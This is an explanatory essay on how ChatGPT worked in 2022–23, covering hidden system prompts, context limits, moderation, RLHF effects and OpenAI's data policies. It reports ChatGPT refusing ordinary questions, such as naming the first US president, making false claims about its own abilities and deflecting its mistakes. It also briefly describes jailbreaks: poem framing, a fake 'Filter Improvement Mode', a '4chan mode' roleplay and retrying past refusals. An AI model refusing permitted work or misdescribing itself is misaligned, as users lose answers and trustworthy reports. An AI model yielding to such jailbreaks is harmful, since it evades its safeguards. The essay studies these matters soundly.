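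In OpenAI's example, the user has written twice. The prompt opens with a start marker, the word "system" and a line break. The instructions after it contain the sentence "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", a request for answers that are as concise as possible, a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021 and the current date, 1 March 2023. An end marker closes the message. The rest of the conversation follows in the same format, with each message between its own pair of markers and labelled "user" or "assistant". It consists of the user's question "How are you", the model's reply "I am doing well!" and the user's new question "How are you now?" To get a reply, the software adds one more start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

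The model ended its reply with an end marker, which Microsoft recommended as the stop sequence. The text it continued was now a transcript in a fixed format, and OpenAI had trained the model on the markers.

The example confirmed that OpenAI's format had a place for hidden instructions, and that these could contain an identity, a knowledge cutoff and a date, like the text users had obtained in December. "You are ChatGPT" replaced "Assistant is", the request for short answers was new, and the line about browsing was gone. OpenAI did not say that the website used exactly this text, so the example is strong evidence of the kind of instructions ChatGPT received but weaker evidence of their exact wording.

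Outsiders saw ChatML as a work in progress. The day after the release, Rickard (2023), in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, wrote that the principles mattered more than the syntax. Developers didn't have to write ChatML themselves because OpenAI's servers converted their messages into it.

With GPT-3, developers could give the model half a sentence and have it supply the rest. OpenAI wrote that it did not currently allow this with partial messages in ChatML. A developer who wanted the model to finish "This morning I decided to eat a giant" had to put those words in a user message and ask for a completion in the system message.

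OpenAI also admitted that system messages were not very effective as of March 2023. The roles were labels that the models had to learn to follow through training, and OpenAI had trained the models on only a few system messages. Examples from the user therefore influenced the models much more, and OpenAI suggested moving instructions into a user message if they had no effect in the system message.

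OpenAI hoped that the labels would help a model tell a developer's instructions from a user's. Research from 2026 is mixed on how well this works. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* found that chat models keep system, user and assistant text apart internally, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that models recognise roles more by the style of the text than by its labels.

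### The browsing line

The line "Browsing: disabled" intrigued users because it sounded like a setting that could be switched on, which suggested that OpenAI had or planned a version of ChatGPT that could use the web. This was plausible, since the company had already built WebGPT. The line could also have simply stated that the model couldn't browse, to discourage it from claiming that it had looked something up.

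OpenAI announced its browsing plugin in March 2023, so those who had read the line as a sign of an unreleased feature were probably right, although the line did not show when the feature would arrive or how it would work. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI made browsing available in June, soon withdrew it because it was getting around paywalls and privacy settings, and brought it back that autumn.

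Many people believed that ChatGPT could already read web pages. They pasted in an address, asked for a summary and got a convincing one. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, tested this with four invented addresses on the technology site Ars Technica. Two had headlines about Taylor Swift and pandas, and ChatGPT rejected them as fictional. The other two shared a believable headline about Swift arguing for science education, but one was dated March 2021 and the other March 2023. ChatGPT summarised the 2021 article in detail but declined to summarise the 2023 one, calling it a hypothetical article from the future.

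The rejections made even Willison briefly wonder whether OpenAI had added web access, but ChatGPT was working from the words in the address. He suggested that anyone still in doubt change an address that seemed to work until it led nowhere, then see whether a summary still appeared. When OpenAI did add browsing, its website showed when ChatGPT had opened a page, which made real access much easier to recognise.

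### Why ChatGPT declined questions about recent events

The hidden instructions are also relevant to a claim in the essay by Fu, Peng and Khot, who credited RLHF with ChatGPT's refusal to discuss events after its training data ended. They thought RLHF had enabled the model to distinguish what was within its knowledge from what wasn't.

But the model could do this without assessing its own knowledge. Its prompt included the current date and the September 2021 cutoff, so it only had to detect that a question was about something after the cutoff.

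*Let's have a chat! A Conversation with ChatGPT* (2023) quotes ChatGPT's reply to a question about the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey. ChatGPT said that it had no access to "information from the future", gave September 2021 as its cutoff, and added that as of that date there had been no significant earthquakes in Turkey in 2023. The reply is a muddled way of saying "I don't know", and it reads as though the model was applying a rule about dates.

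Willison's last two web addresses come close to a controlled test. They had the same headline but different dates, and neither article existed. If ChatGPT had been checking whether its training data included each article, it should have declined both, but it declined only the one dated after its training cutoff.

The instructions alone don't explain why ChatGPT declined to describe events after its cutoff. A model with only pretraining could receive the same lines and still write a news report about the earthquake. ChatGPT must have learned to decline in later training, probably through fine-tuning and RLHF. Training may also have taught it the cutoff. In March 2023, one user reported that the model gave the correct date when the instructions were present. Without them, it said that it had no real-time information and that its last update was in September 2021. So the current date came from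 the prompt, but the cutoff seems to have been in the weights as well, possibly because OpenAI's training conversations had included it.

In February and March 2023, ChatGPT sometimes still described events of those months as being in the future, although its prompt apparently included the current date throughout this period. If so, the model was giving more weight to the cutoff than to the date, which would fit OpenAI's admission about system messages.

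Fu and colleagues were therefore probably right that training produced the refusals, but the refusals are poor evidence that the model could detect the limits of its knowledge. Testing that would require asking about obscure events from before the cutoff, and ChatGPT often invented answers to such questions.

### How much of a conversation fit

The prompt and the answer had to fit together in the context window, which was 4,096 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model OpenAI said it was using in ChatGPT. When a conversation grew too long, part of it had to be left out. Microsoft told developers that the simplest approach was to drop the oldest messages, and its sample code put the instructions at the top of every prompt.

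Take an illustrative case, with numbers chosen for the example. The hidden instructions use 40 tokens, the software reserves 500 for the answer, and the user's new message is 100 tokens long. Each past exchange, meaning one message and its answer, takes 400. The number of past exchanges that fit is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{4096 - 40 - 500 - 100}{400} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 8.64 \rfloor = 8$$

The eight exchanges take up 3,200 tokens, which leaves 256 unused. The model therefore still receives the whole conversation when the user sends a ninth message, but the first exchange drops out when they send a tenth. If the user gave their name only in that exchange, the model could no longer supply it, even though the user could still see it on their screen.

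The labels also use some of the available tokens. In Microsoft's documentation, a prompt whose only message is "Hello" has seven tokens. One is the word itself, four mark the message and its role, and two open the assistant's reply. In the example above, the labels would add about 90 tokens, so eight exchanges would still fit.

A longer message leaves less room for the earlier conversation. If the new message were a 2,000-token report instead of a 100-token question, only three past exchanges would fit.

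Resending the conversation also makes the model process far more text than the user types. In the example, it processes 3,340 tokens to answer a ninth message of 100 tokens. Developers paid for all of these tokens, and Microsoft warned them that longer prompts cost more and take longer to answer.

PC Guide's *Does Chat GPT have a word limit?* reported that, according to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT could refer back to about 3,000 words, or 4,000 tokens, of the current conversation. This matches the API limit of 4,096 tokens, which is roughly 3,070 English words. PC Guide told readers they would have to start a new chat once they reached the limit. With the method Microsoft described, the conversation could continue, but the model would no longer receive its beginning.

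Two other sources gave figures that disagreed with the help pages, which were the best evidence available before March. In January 2023, yters, a user of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, wrote that ChatGPT had access to only 2,048 tokens, the limit of the original GPT-3. *Let's have a chat!* gave a maximum input of 5,000.

Some users' experiences didn't fit the official figure. In *13,000 tokens back*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that ChatGPT could repeat the opening of a conversation about 13,000 tokens long. The user had searched the page to check that the passage hadn't been repeated along the way. Someone replied that the model might have a larger window, or that the website might be summarising older messages. The website might also have kept the first message and removed some from the middle, in which case ChatGPT would have passed this test with a 4,096-token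 window. Microsoft's advice to remove the oldest messages first was for developers, and OpenAI had not said which messages its own website dropped. One informal test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that we would be assuming, not reporting, if we said the website dropped the oldest messages first.

Other users found that ChatGPT forgot even recent text. In *ChatGPT forgets everything after a few hours?*, a user said that after a break of a few hours and a page reload, ChatGPT could not translate the last paragraph it had written, and instead translated something from days earlier. The context limit can't cause this, because the oldest text should be dropped first. Since the model receives only the text that the website sends, a fault in retrieving the conversation would look to the user like a failure of memory.

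*Pair Programming* describes GPT-4's context window as eight times the size of ChatGPT's, or roughly 25,000 words, but this applied only to the largest version of GPT-4.

In this period, the prompt for a new chat included no messages from the user's other chats. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes a later feature that carries details from one chat to another. In April 2025, the company extended this feature to all of a user's past conversations.

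### The moderation filter

ChatGPT's website used the Moderation API, a separate model that classifies text, to warn about or block some messages. The model scores a passage in several categories, such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and flags the passage if any score is high enough. OpenAI said at launch that it expected the filter to miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text.

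For example, if a novelist asked for a fight scene, ChatGPT's model could write it and the filter could still flag it as violent. The model could also decline a request that the filter did not flag.

Readers of a transcript can usually tell the model's refusals from the website's moderation notices. A refusal in ChatGPT's own words, often beginning with an apology, came from the model and so mostly from its training, while a notice that the content might violate OpenAI's policy came from the website. The filter's result was not part of the conversation, and nothing OpenAI published suggests that it went into the prompt, so ChatGPT was probably guessing when a user asked why a message had been flagged.

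## What could be inferred from ChatGPT's answers?

Most people who wanted to know how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT could only ask it questions and try to infer the causes of its odd answers. Several causes can produce the same answer. If ChatGPT says it knows nothing about bees, the reason could be a filter, a hidden instruction, a rule someone deliberately trained into it, or a habit that spread from unrelated training examples. An answer helps to distinguish between these explanations only if they predict different answers.

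### "As a language model"

ChatGPT often said that it was a language model trained by OpenAI and then listed things it couldn't do, but the list was often wrong. When one user typed "Good morning" with "bee" in brackets, ChatGPT replied that it could not take part in conversations and had no knowledge of bees. It later gave the same user a good answer about how fast a bee's wings beat. Another user asked whether it could lie or say who the first US president was, and ChatGPT said it could do neither. It then named the sixteenth president and the second, but still declined to name the first.

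Many people thought ChatGPT's answers about itself were scripted. In a Slashdot discussion from 10 December 2022, *What Does ChatGPT Say About Itself?*, one user called most of the chatbot's answers about its sources "pre-scripted". Others suggested that a classifier detected certain topics and switched ChatGPT into a mode that wrote canned deflections.

The transcripts don't fit the idea that ChatGPT was using fixed scripts. When one user asked whether it could reveal that it was a mechanical turk (a machine with a person hidden inside), it answered that it could not reveal its "true nature as a mechanical turk", which nobody at OpenAI would have written in advance. Its replies to the same question also varied. On one attempt at the president question, ChatGPT refused all direct questions about history, and on another it refused only that one. Asked whether it could generate random numbers,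 it said no about 80% of the time. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a classifier with a fixed reply should have produced that denial always or never. The version with a special writing mode could account for this variation, but ordinary training explains the replies without it.

Some users instead suspected hidden instructions, such as an order to explain away any inconsistency. The short instructions that users recovered in the first week contained nothing like that.

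That left training. In December 2022, a critic of OpenAI's safety work and a researcher who had helped develop RLHF disagreed about what kind of training it was. The critic supposed that OpenAI had trained the denials in and believed most of them were true. If so, the company was probably surprised when users got round them within a day.

The researcher thought most of the replies were not canned, and that the model had generalised from a few human demonstrations containing lines like "As a language model, I am not capable of browsing the internet". Some raters may then have preferred a long, not quite accurate refusal to a bland and accurate one.

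The demonstration in this example is true, but a model that learns from it also has to learn which other endings would be true. "I can't browse the internet" is correct and "I can't generate random numbers" is not, but the wording doesn't show which is which. The researcher therefore blamed a combination of two failings. The model produced whatever resembled a high-scoring answer, and it had too little information about itself to learn the rule "say only true things about yourself".

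The content of the denials favours this explanation. ChatGPT told one user that it was not capable of providing false answers. OpenAI is unlikely to have taught it to say that, since the company had warned in the launch post that it would give false answers. The critic later accepted that OpenAI had not trained the replies in detail, but said it must have trained something, since the same kind of reply kept appearing. In March 2023 Jan Leike said that raters had ranked the phrase highly, which supports the researcher's guess about the raters. The guess about the demonstrations has no similar support.

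Repeated denials within one conversation add little evidence, far less than the same number of denials in separate conversations. Once ChatGPT had said that it couldn't name the first president, that statement was part of the prompt for its later replies and made another refusal more likely.

A related complaint was that ChatGPT would not admit mistakes. When users pressed it about one, it tended to apologise in case its previous response had been "unclear" or "misleading", which some users half-jokingly called gaslighting. One asked whether reinforcement learning had taught it to defend its mistakes or whether it was continuing the conversation in a likely way. People arguing on the internet rarely say that they were completely wrong, so pretraining alone could produce the habit. Raters who missed the original mistake could also have rewarded the habit. Running the same conversations on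 the model before and after reinforcement learning could test these explanations, but OpenAI had not released the earlier version.

Even repeated refusals are poor evidence that ChatGPT was unable to answer a question. Users got instructions for hotwiring a car by asking for a poem or by announcing a made-up "Filter Improvement Mode". One writer suggested that fine-tuning blocks only the usual ways of asking and leaves the underlying ability in place, but conceded that nobody could check this. Still, a single correct answer shows that the model was able to give it.

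The successful tricks don't show that OpenAI was surprised, either. The company had written at launch that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", so it knew of some failures, though perhaps not how easily users would find them. The critic suggested that a company could settle such disputes by publishing a hash of each attack it already knew about. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but impractical to turn back into the text. After users found the same attack, the company could release the text, and anyone could check it against the hash.

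### Asking ChatGPT about itself

ChatGPT sometimes denied abilities it had and sometimes appeared to have abilities it lacked. In a Los Angeles Times interview quoted on Slashdot, it said, correctly, that it had no internet access. One user in the Slashdot discussion insisted that it did, because it would summarise a Reddit thread or a current news story from a link.

ChatGPT's summaries of linked pages were guesses based on the words in the address, as Willison showed with invented links in March 2023. He also gave it a link to a Google document that anyone with the link could read. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the document and asked for the text or a "publicly accessible link". It was true that it could not access the document, but the request wrongly implied that it could open some links. When it declined to summarise an invented story about Taylor Swift and a panda, it said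 that it could not generate fictional content. This was false, since people were already using it to write stories.

Comparing ChatGPT's answers was more informative than asking it about its abilities. Its first model summarised one of the nonexistent articles as a report on a tweet by Swift about science teachers. When Willison gave GPT-4 the same web address, it described an opinion piece written by Swift herself. Readers could tell that at least one summary was wrong without knowing how the software worked. GPT-4 sometimes refused such requests and correctly explained that it could not open live websites, but Willison found no pattern in when it refused.

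A general reason to distrust such self-descriptions is that ChatGPT's pretraining text ended about a year before the chatbot existed, so it contained no description of it. The model's statements about itself had to come from its prompt, later training, or what people had written about other AI systems, real and fictional. It had no access to OpenAI's training records, and a trainer who asked it about them usually could not check the answer.

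Other chatbots had the same problem. Willison's *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself* (2023) used Google's Bard as its example and corrected the claim that Bard was trained on Gmail. In a passage quoted on the same blog, the journalist James Vincent described how Bard told a user that it had already been shut down, citing a comment that joked about this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then reported that Bard had been shut down, citing a news article about Bard's answer.

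A reader could infer something about the system from a correct current date, but almost nothing from the statement "I was trained on Wikipedia." The statement was a reasonable guess for ChatGPT, but a model could produce it whether or not it was true, because people had often written the same about language models.

### Comparisons with Anthropic and Redwood Research

Other organisations had published more than OpenAI about training similar systems, so people used their work to fill the gaps.

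ChatGPT was compared to an assistant that Anthropic had described in a series of papers. Both were dialogue models trained with RLHF, and both presented themselves as friendly bots that people came to for information. Anthropic's was also called "Assistant", the name in ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and had the same rather prim, moralising tone. One reader suggested that Anthropic had known about OpenAI's project and built a copy to study. The resemblance is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and two groups with a shared background and the same method could easily build similar assistants.

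Anthropic's data was more useful for judging how hard it is to find a model's weaknesses before release. The company had paid 324 crowd workers to try to make its models misbehave. A reader who browsed the published transcripts and compared them with ChatGPT's misbehavior found even the most successful attempts on the best RLHF model fairly tame. Internet users had made ChatGPT behave far worse in a day. Unless Anthropic was much better than OpenAI at training harmless assistants, the crowd workers had missed many weaknesses.

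That doesn't mean OpenAI had missed it too. Anthropic's paper also reported that its own staff had informally found "roleplay attacks". In one, they asked the model to enter "4chan mode", named after the notoriously abusive forum, and it produced offensive text. The RLHF researcher took this as a sign that such attacks are easy to find internally and hard to fix. Both readings fit the data, because a test by paid outsiders is little evidence of what the developers know. The comparison made it plausible that ChatGPT's weaknesses were typical of the method, but it could not establish what OpenAI had tested.

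A widely read essay of December 2022 explained ChatGPT's training by comparing it to a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to the essay, testers ask the model provocative questions, and OpenAI "punishes" bad answers and "rewards" good ones. The essay acknowledged that OpenAI had not released the details, and it used Redwood's experience to estimate how well such training could work. Redwood had tried to keep violence out of AI-written stories. It needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts still produced violent text.

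If every further halving also took 6,000 examples, reducing failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would require between six and seven halvings, or about 40,000 examples. According to the essay, progress probably wouldn't continue so steadily. The more basic problem is that the figure of 6,000 comes from a different method and a different task, so we can't use it to estimate how many examples OpenAI needed. The essay said that Redwood had used RLHF, which changes the model that writes the text, but Redwood had trained a classifier to reject violent continuations proposed by a separate story-writing model.

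The essay was more accurate about the raters' instructions. It guessed that they had three aims: answers should be helpful and sound authoritative, be true, and not offend. Apart from "sound authoritative", this is close to the helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness that OpenAI had asked InstructGPT's labelers to judge. The essay argued that odd answers appear where the aims conflict. For example, it argued that ChatGPT avoided saying that men are taller than women on average because not offending had taken priority over truth. This is plausible, but an over-general habit of refusing questions about groups would have produced the same behaviour.

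The essay also said that OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT to get free help in finding its weaknesses. OpenAI did later add users' tricks to its training data, but this does not show that it released the chatbot for that purpose, since any sensible developer would have used them anyway.

### Why ChatGPT could suddenly rhyme

At launch, ChatGPT could write long stretches of verse with perfect rhymes, many of them less clichéd than those in pop songs. Earlier GPT-3 models had done this only a little, and not convincingly. This was surprising because a language model receives tokens instead of letters or sounds, and the tokens themselves don't show that "though" rhymes with "snow" but not with "tough".

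People wondered whether OpenAI had done something special to improve ChatGPT's rhyming. On Twitter, Leike said he knew of no sudden improvement, and denied that OpenAI had added rhyming dictionaries, rewritten text in a phonetic alphabet or changed how the model split text into tokens. He was in a good position to know about deliberate measures, but he could have missed an unplanned effect of the raters' choices.

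A writer who had experimented with GPT-3's poetry for years concluded that ChatGPT had learned to write one kind of poem rather than to rhyme in general. Almost all its poems had four-line stanzas, end rhymes, very regular lines and a cheerful ending. The writer proposed that raters probably favoured rhymed poems because anyone literate in English can tell whether a poem rhymes, while free verse is difficult to judge. The reward model, like ChatGPT, worked with tokens, so it could recognise only pairs of words that it had memorised as rhymes. Training then taught ChatGPT to avoid hard problems by staying within the rhymes it knew.

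RLHF can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. If training with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ reached its optimum, and we leave out InstructGPT's pretraining term, the probability of an answer would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model is equally likely to write a rhymed poem or an unrhymed one, and the reward model scores the rhymed one higher by 0.1, which corresponds to only a 52.5% chance that a rater would prefer it. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a model trained to the optimum would write the rhymed poem $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often as the unrhymed one. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it still shifts the model toward rhymed poems. Nothing in the objective rewards variety, because the reward model scores each answer separately, regardless of how many other users got the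 same kind of poem.

If the explanation is right, ChatGPT should do badly when someone else chooses the words. When asked to explain a new pun, it gave six different explanations, all wrong. Another user tried it on some unusual words and found that it got many rhymes right but made a few strange mistakes. The first writer objected that this still let the model choose its own rhymes, and that a proper test would ask whether two words chosen by the user rhyme. Neither reported a systematic test, so it remains unclear how much ChatGPT had learned about how words sound.

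The narrow range of ChatGPT's answers is better documented. In 2023, Sawicki and colleagues tried to get GPT models to imitate Walt Whitman, who is known for not rhyming. Even with 17 of his poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the generated poems departed from rhymed, regular stanzas. Jentzsch and Kersting found in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) that more than 90% of the 1,008 jokes ChatGPT told were the same 25.

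These results support the claim that training had narrowed ChatGPT's output, but they don't show that the raters' taste in poetry was the cause. Showing that would require the raters' rankings, which OpenAI has never published. Users noticed that Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which had also gone through preference training, wrote much more varied verse, so the method doesn't inevitably lead to rhyming.

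Good rhyming also suggested that the model planned ahead, since a writer who picks the last word of a line without preparation will often get stuck. The RLHF researcher suggested that the original model might already look ahead to several plausible endings, and that fine-tuning might only make it follow them more consistently. The two explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart from the text alone. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked inside one of their own models and found that it considered possible rhyme words before starting a line. This makes planning by ChatGPT more plausible, although Anthropic studied a different and later model.

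### Did ChatGPT change from week to week?

In December 2022, users began to report that tricks for getting around ChatGPT's refusals had stopped working. One user copied published prompts word for word but could not reproduce the results, and the user's own tricks from a few days earlier no longer worked either.

In its release notes of 15 December, OpenAI instead announced that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse questions. The users could still be right, since OpenAI could have made the model more relaxed about ordinary questions and stricter about known tricks. But the company's short entries from December to February don't mention any work on tricks. OpenAI may have changed the model without logging it, or adjusted the separate moderation filter.

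A trick could also fail by chance. ChatGPT picks its tokens partly at random, and one user found that pressing the "try again" button was often enough to get past a refusal. If a trick works 30% of the time, the probability that it fails three times in a row is $0.7^3$, or about 34%, even if nothing has changed. People also tended to post their successes, so a published trick probably looked more reliable than it was.

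The January updates were no easier to verify. On 30 January, OpenAI announced improvements in factuality and mathematics but gave no test results. To check, a user would have needed ChatGPT's answers to a set of problems from before that date, and enough problems to rule out luck. After 13 February, subscribers and free users also had different default models, so comparing their answers meant comparing different models.

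The API later made proper comparisons possible, because OpenAI offered dated versions of its models there. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They published these results, among others, in July:

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
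| Said correctly whether a number was prime | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Answered a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Many readers took the first two rows as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable. Days earlier, OpenAI's head of product, Peter Welinder, had denied this and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more.

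Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that the study did not support the readers' conclusion. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. When they tried composite numbers, each model mostly gave the same answer whether or not the number was prime. GPT-4 had apparently switched its default answer from "yes" to "no".

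The coding test had a different flaw. The June models put formatting marks around their code so that it would display properly in a chat window. The study submitted the whole reply to an automatic judge, which rejected it because of the marks. With the marks removed, GPT-4 passed 70% of the problems in June, against 52% in March, so its code had improved.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper to use equal numbers of primes and composites. On this test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. This was a real decline on this prompt, though much smaller than the original figures suggested. One reason seems to be that the June version followed the instruction to reason step by step less often, which is a change in behavior more than a loss of mathematical knowledge.

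The study did show that OpenAI's models could behave very differently after three months, in ways users had not asked for and could not easily predict. A program that expected bare code would have broken in June even though the code was better. Users' reports that ChatGPT had changed in the winter of 2022–23, when there were no dated versions to test, are therefore believable in general. They are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI had changed, or whether the model had become better or worse.

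## What did OpenAI say it did with users' conversations?

In its early FAQ, OpenAI told ChatGPT's users that it would use their conversations for training. By the end of April 2023, it had stopped training on what developers sent through the API unless they agreed, and had given users of the website ways to opt out. But it still used website conversations for training by default, as it does in 2026.

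### The first notices and the FAQ

New users clicked through three notices, shown in screenshots in *Appendix 2*, a supplementary file hosted by the academic publisher Springer Nature. In the first, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might give incorrect, misleading or offensive answers. In the second, headed "How we collect data", it wrote that its AI trainers might review conversations "to improve our systems", and asked people not to share sensitive information. In the third, it invited them to mark responses as good or unhelpful and to leave feedback in its group chat on Discord.

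OpenAI did not mention training the model in any of these notices, so a new user could easily have thought that staff would only read chats to look for faults. It was blunter in the FAQ, a page on its help site. Christopher Penn, in *You Ask, I Answer*, a video for marketers from January 2023, read out the question "Will you use my conversations for training?" and OpenAI's answer, which was "Yes", followed by the sentence about review by AI trainers. (Penn called this a term of service, but the same question appears in the FAQ.)

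OpenAI's answer didn't specify what its trainers would do with the conversations they reviewed, or how many they would look at. A trainer could write a better reply, rank alternative replies, label the text for a filter or report a problem to an engineer. Only the first two produce the kind of data that OpenAI had described in the launch post. Penn supposed that OpenAI was adding everyone's prompts and answers to the training data for its next model, but told viewers that this was "purely speculation".

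OpenAI also wrote on its help site that it was "not able to delete specific prompts" from a user's history, so it advised against sharing sensitive information. For example, a doctor who had pasted a patient's name into a chat could not have just that message removed. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* quoted the help site on 1 March 2023.

The FAQ is still online as OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, but by August 2026 its answer on training had changed from "Yes" to "we may use your content to train our models", with instructions for opting out. OpenAI still wrote that it could not delete specific prompts, but it also still described ChatGPT as fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 and not connected to the internet, both long out of date. The unrevised answers are probably better evidence of what OpenAI told people in early 2023 than of what it does now.

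### The terms of use and the privacy policy

The 14 March version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) allowed the company to use content from anything other than the API to develop and improve its services. "Content" meant both what the user typed and what the model wrote back. Users who objected could opt out by filling in a form, but OpenAI warned that this might make the services less able to handle their particular needs.

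In the same section, OpenAI stated that users owned their input, and it assigned them its rights in the output. OpenAI could still train on their conversations. For example, someone who wrote a short story with ChatGPT's help could sell it, and OpenAI could use all the drafts for training.

OpenAI seems to have released ChatGPT under terms written mainly for developers. In the rules of its launch contest, it referred entrants to terms of use in the API section of its website.

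The archived privacy policy closest to this period is OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023), published on 23 June. In it, OpenAI wrote more explicitly than in the March terms that it might use people's content "to train the models that power ChatGPT". It set no fixed limit on how long it would keep a conversation. It would keep personal information for as long as necessary to provide the service, or for other purposes such as safety and legal disputes. It could also give this information to outside vendors working on its instructions.

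### Feedback buttons and the contest

Users' feedback could supply example answers for supervised fine-tuning and comparisons for the reward model, but little of it came in the right form.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons recorded one opinion about one answer. The reward model's formula needs a pair of answers, so a single vote doesn't fit it. OpenAI could have used a different formula, such as

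$$P(\text{thumbs up} \mid x, y) = \sigma(r(x,y))$$

With this formula, an answer that scores 1.2 has a 77% chance of a thumbs up. The zero point now matters, because adding 100 to every score would raise every predicted chance to almost 100%. OpenAI could also have used the votes to choose answers for the model to imitate, as it had done with labelers' top-rated answers in FeedME. But users had no guidelines for voting, and a student might well give a thumbs up to a confident wrong answer.

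Users could also write comments in a feedback form. A comment that gives the correct answer is nearly a finished training example, but if it only complains about a mistake, someone still has to write the correction. The March 2023 terms let OpenAI use feedback "without restriction or compensation", which includes using it for training, but they don't show that OpenAI did so.

Regenerated answers most resembled the rankings. If a user asked for three answers to one prompt, gave the last a thumbs up and the others a thumbs down, OpenAI would have two comparisons, each showing that the user preferred the last answer. Without the votes, a request for another answer is ambiguous, since someone who asks for a second limerick may have enjoyed the first. Penn pointed out that repeated requests for changes also suggest that a user is unhappy, even if they never vote.

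OpenAI also asked users to report when the content filter flagged something harmless or missed something unsafe. The most direct use of these reports was as training data for the filter.

The Feedback Contest was aimed more at finding risks than at collecting ratings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), people could enter from 30 November to 31 December 2022, though residents of Italy could not. Up to twenty entrants would win $500 each in API credits. Three employees would judge the entries in January, giving equal weight to whether the feedback clarified harms likely to arise in ordinary use, whether it was new to OpenAI, and whether it suggested ways to hear from more kinds of people.

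An entry that described a harmful answer and the prompt that produced it could have become a test case or a prompt for later training, unlike a proposal for consulting more people. Entrants gave OpenAI a permanent licence to use their submissions for its "business purposes", but OpenAI did not mention model training in the rules.

OpenAI had given itself permission to train on feedback from most of these channels but had not said that it would. In the launch post, it said only that feedback would aid its "ongoing work to improve this system". The "Yes" in the FAQ was about conversations in general and did not specifically mention votes, comments or regenerated answers.

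### The API change of 1 March 2023

From 1 March 2023, the day it opened the API for ChatGPT's model, OpenAI would use developers' data to improve its services only if they opted in. Until then, it could use their data unless they had opted out. The change did not apply to older data, which "may have been used for improvement" if the customer had not opted out, according to the terms quoted by Gizmodo (2023).

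OpenAI also introduced a 30-day limit on keeping API data, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the company would consider shorter periods case by case. During the 30 days, OpenAI and its contractors could access the data to look for abuse, so people might still read text that OpenAI had promised not to train on.

Developers had long complained about the old policy. TechCrunch reported that they saw it as a privacy risk and as a way for OpenAI to profit from their data. OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT on prompts that customers typed into its Playground page.

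Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that some of the changes were not new, since API users had always owned their input and output. He said the company had rewritten its terms in response to customer feedback and emerging legal challenges around generative AI.

Brockman's answer concerned ownership, but the default for training did change. In a CNBC interview in May, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies on API Customer Data to Train ChatGPT*, Altman said that customers clearly did not want OpenAI to train on their data, "so we've changed our plans", and that the company had not trained on API data "for a while". That could mean the two months since March, or that OpenAI had stopped before it changed the terms.

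The new rule did not cover ChatGPT itself. Paying for a ChatGPT subscription made no difference, because the terms separated the API from everything else and not paying customers from free ones. The boundary could be hard for users to see. Snapchat, for example, was an API customer and had a chatbot called My AI. If a teenager asked My AI about acne, OpenAI would receive the question through the API and had promised not to train on it. If the same teenager asked on ChatGPT's website, OpenAI might use the question for training. (Snapchat's own use of the question was a matter for Snapchat's policies.)

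### The exposure of 20 March

Nineteen days later, the fault in ChatGPT's website let some users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI said the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both people were active at about the same time. Even a title can reveal a lot if it is something like "Telling my husband I lost my job".

OpenAI traced the problem to a change it had made to its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time, which caused a surge of cancelled requests. For the next nine hours, a subscriber who opened the subscription management page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and the last four digits and expiry date of their credit card. OpenAI's system also sent some subscription confirmations to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that very few users' payment details had reached anyone else. It later restored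 the chat histories, except for a few hours of them.

The exposure gave people a practical reason to care how long OpenAI kept their chats, because OpenAI's policies limited what the company chose to do with stored conversations but could not prevent an accident.

### The Italian order and the new setting

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, says in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) that it opened its inquiry after press reports about the fault. On 30 March, its president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The order covered much more than the fault, as the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

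In April, the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. According to Chiara (2025), a legal scholar's report on the case, OpenAI had to provide a privacy policy explaining how it handled people's data. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training, and let them have false information about themselves corrected or erased. It had to ask users' ages, present a plan for stronger age checks, and run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

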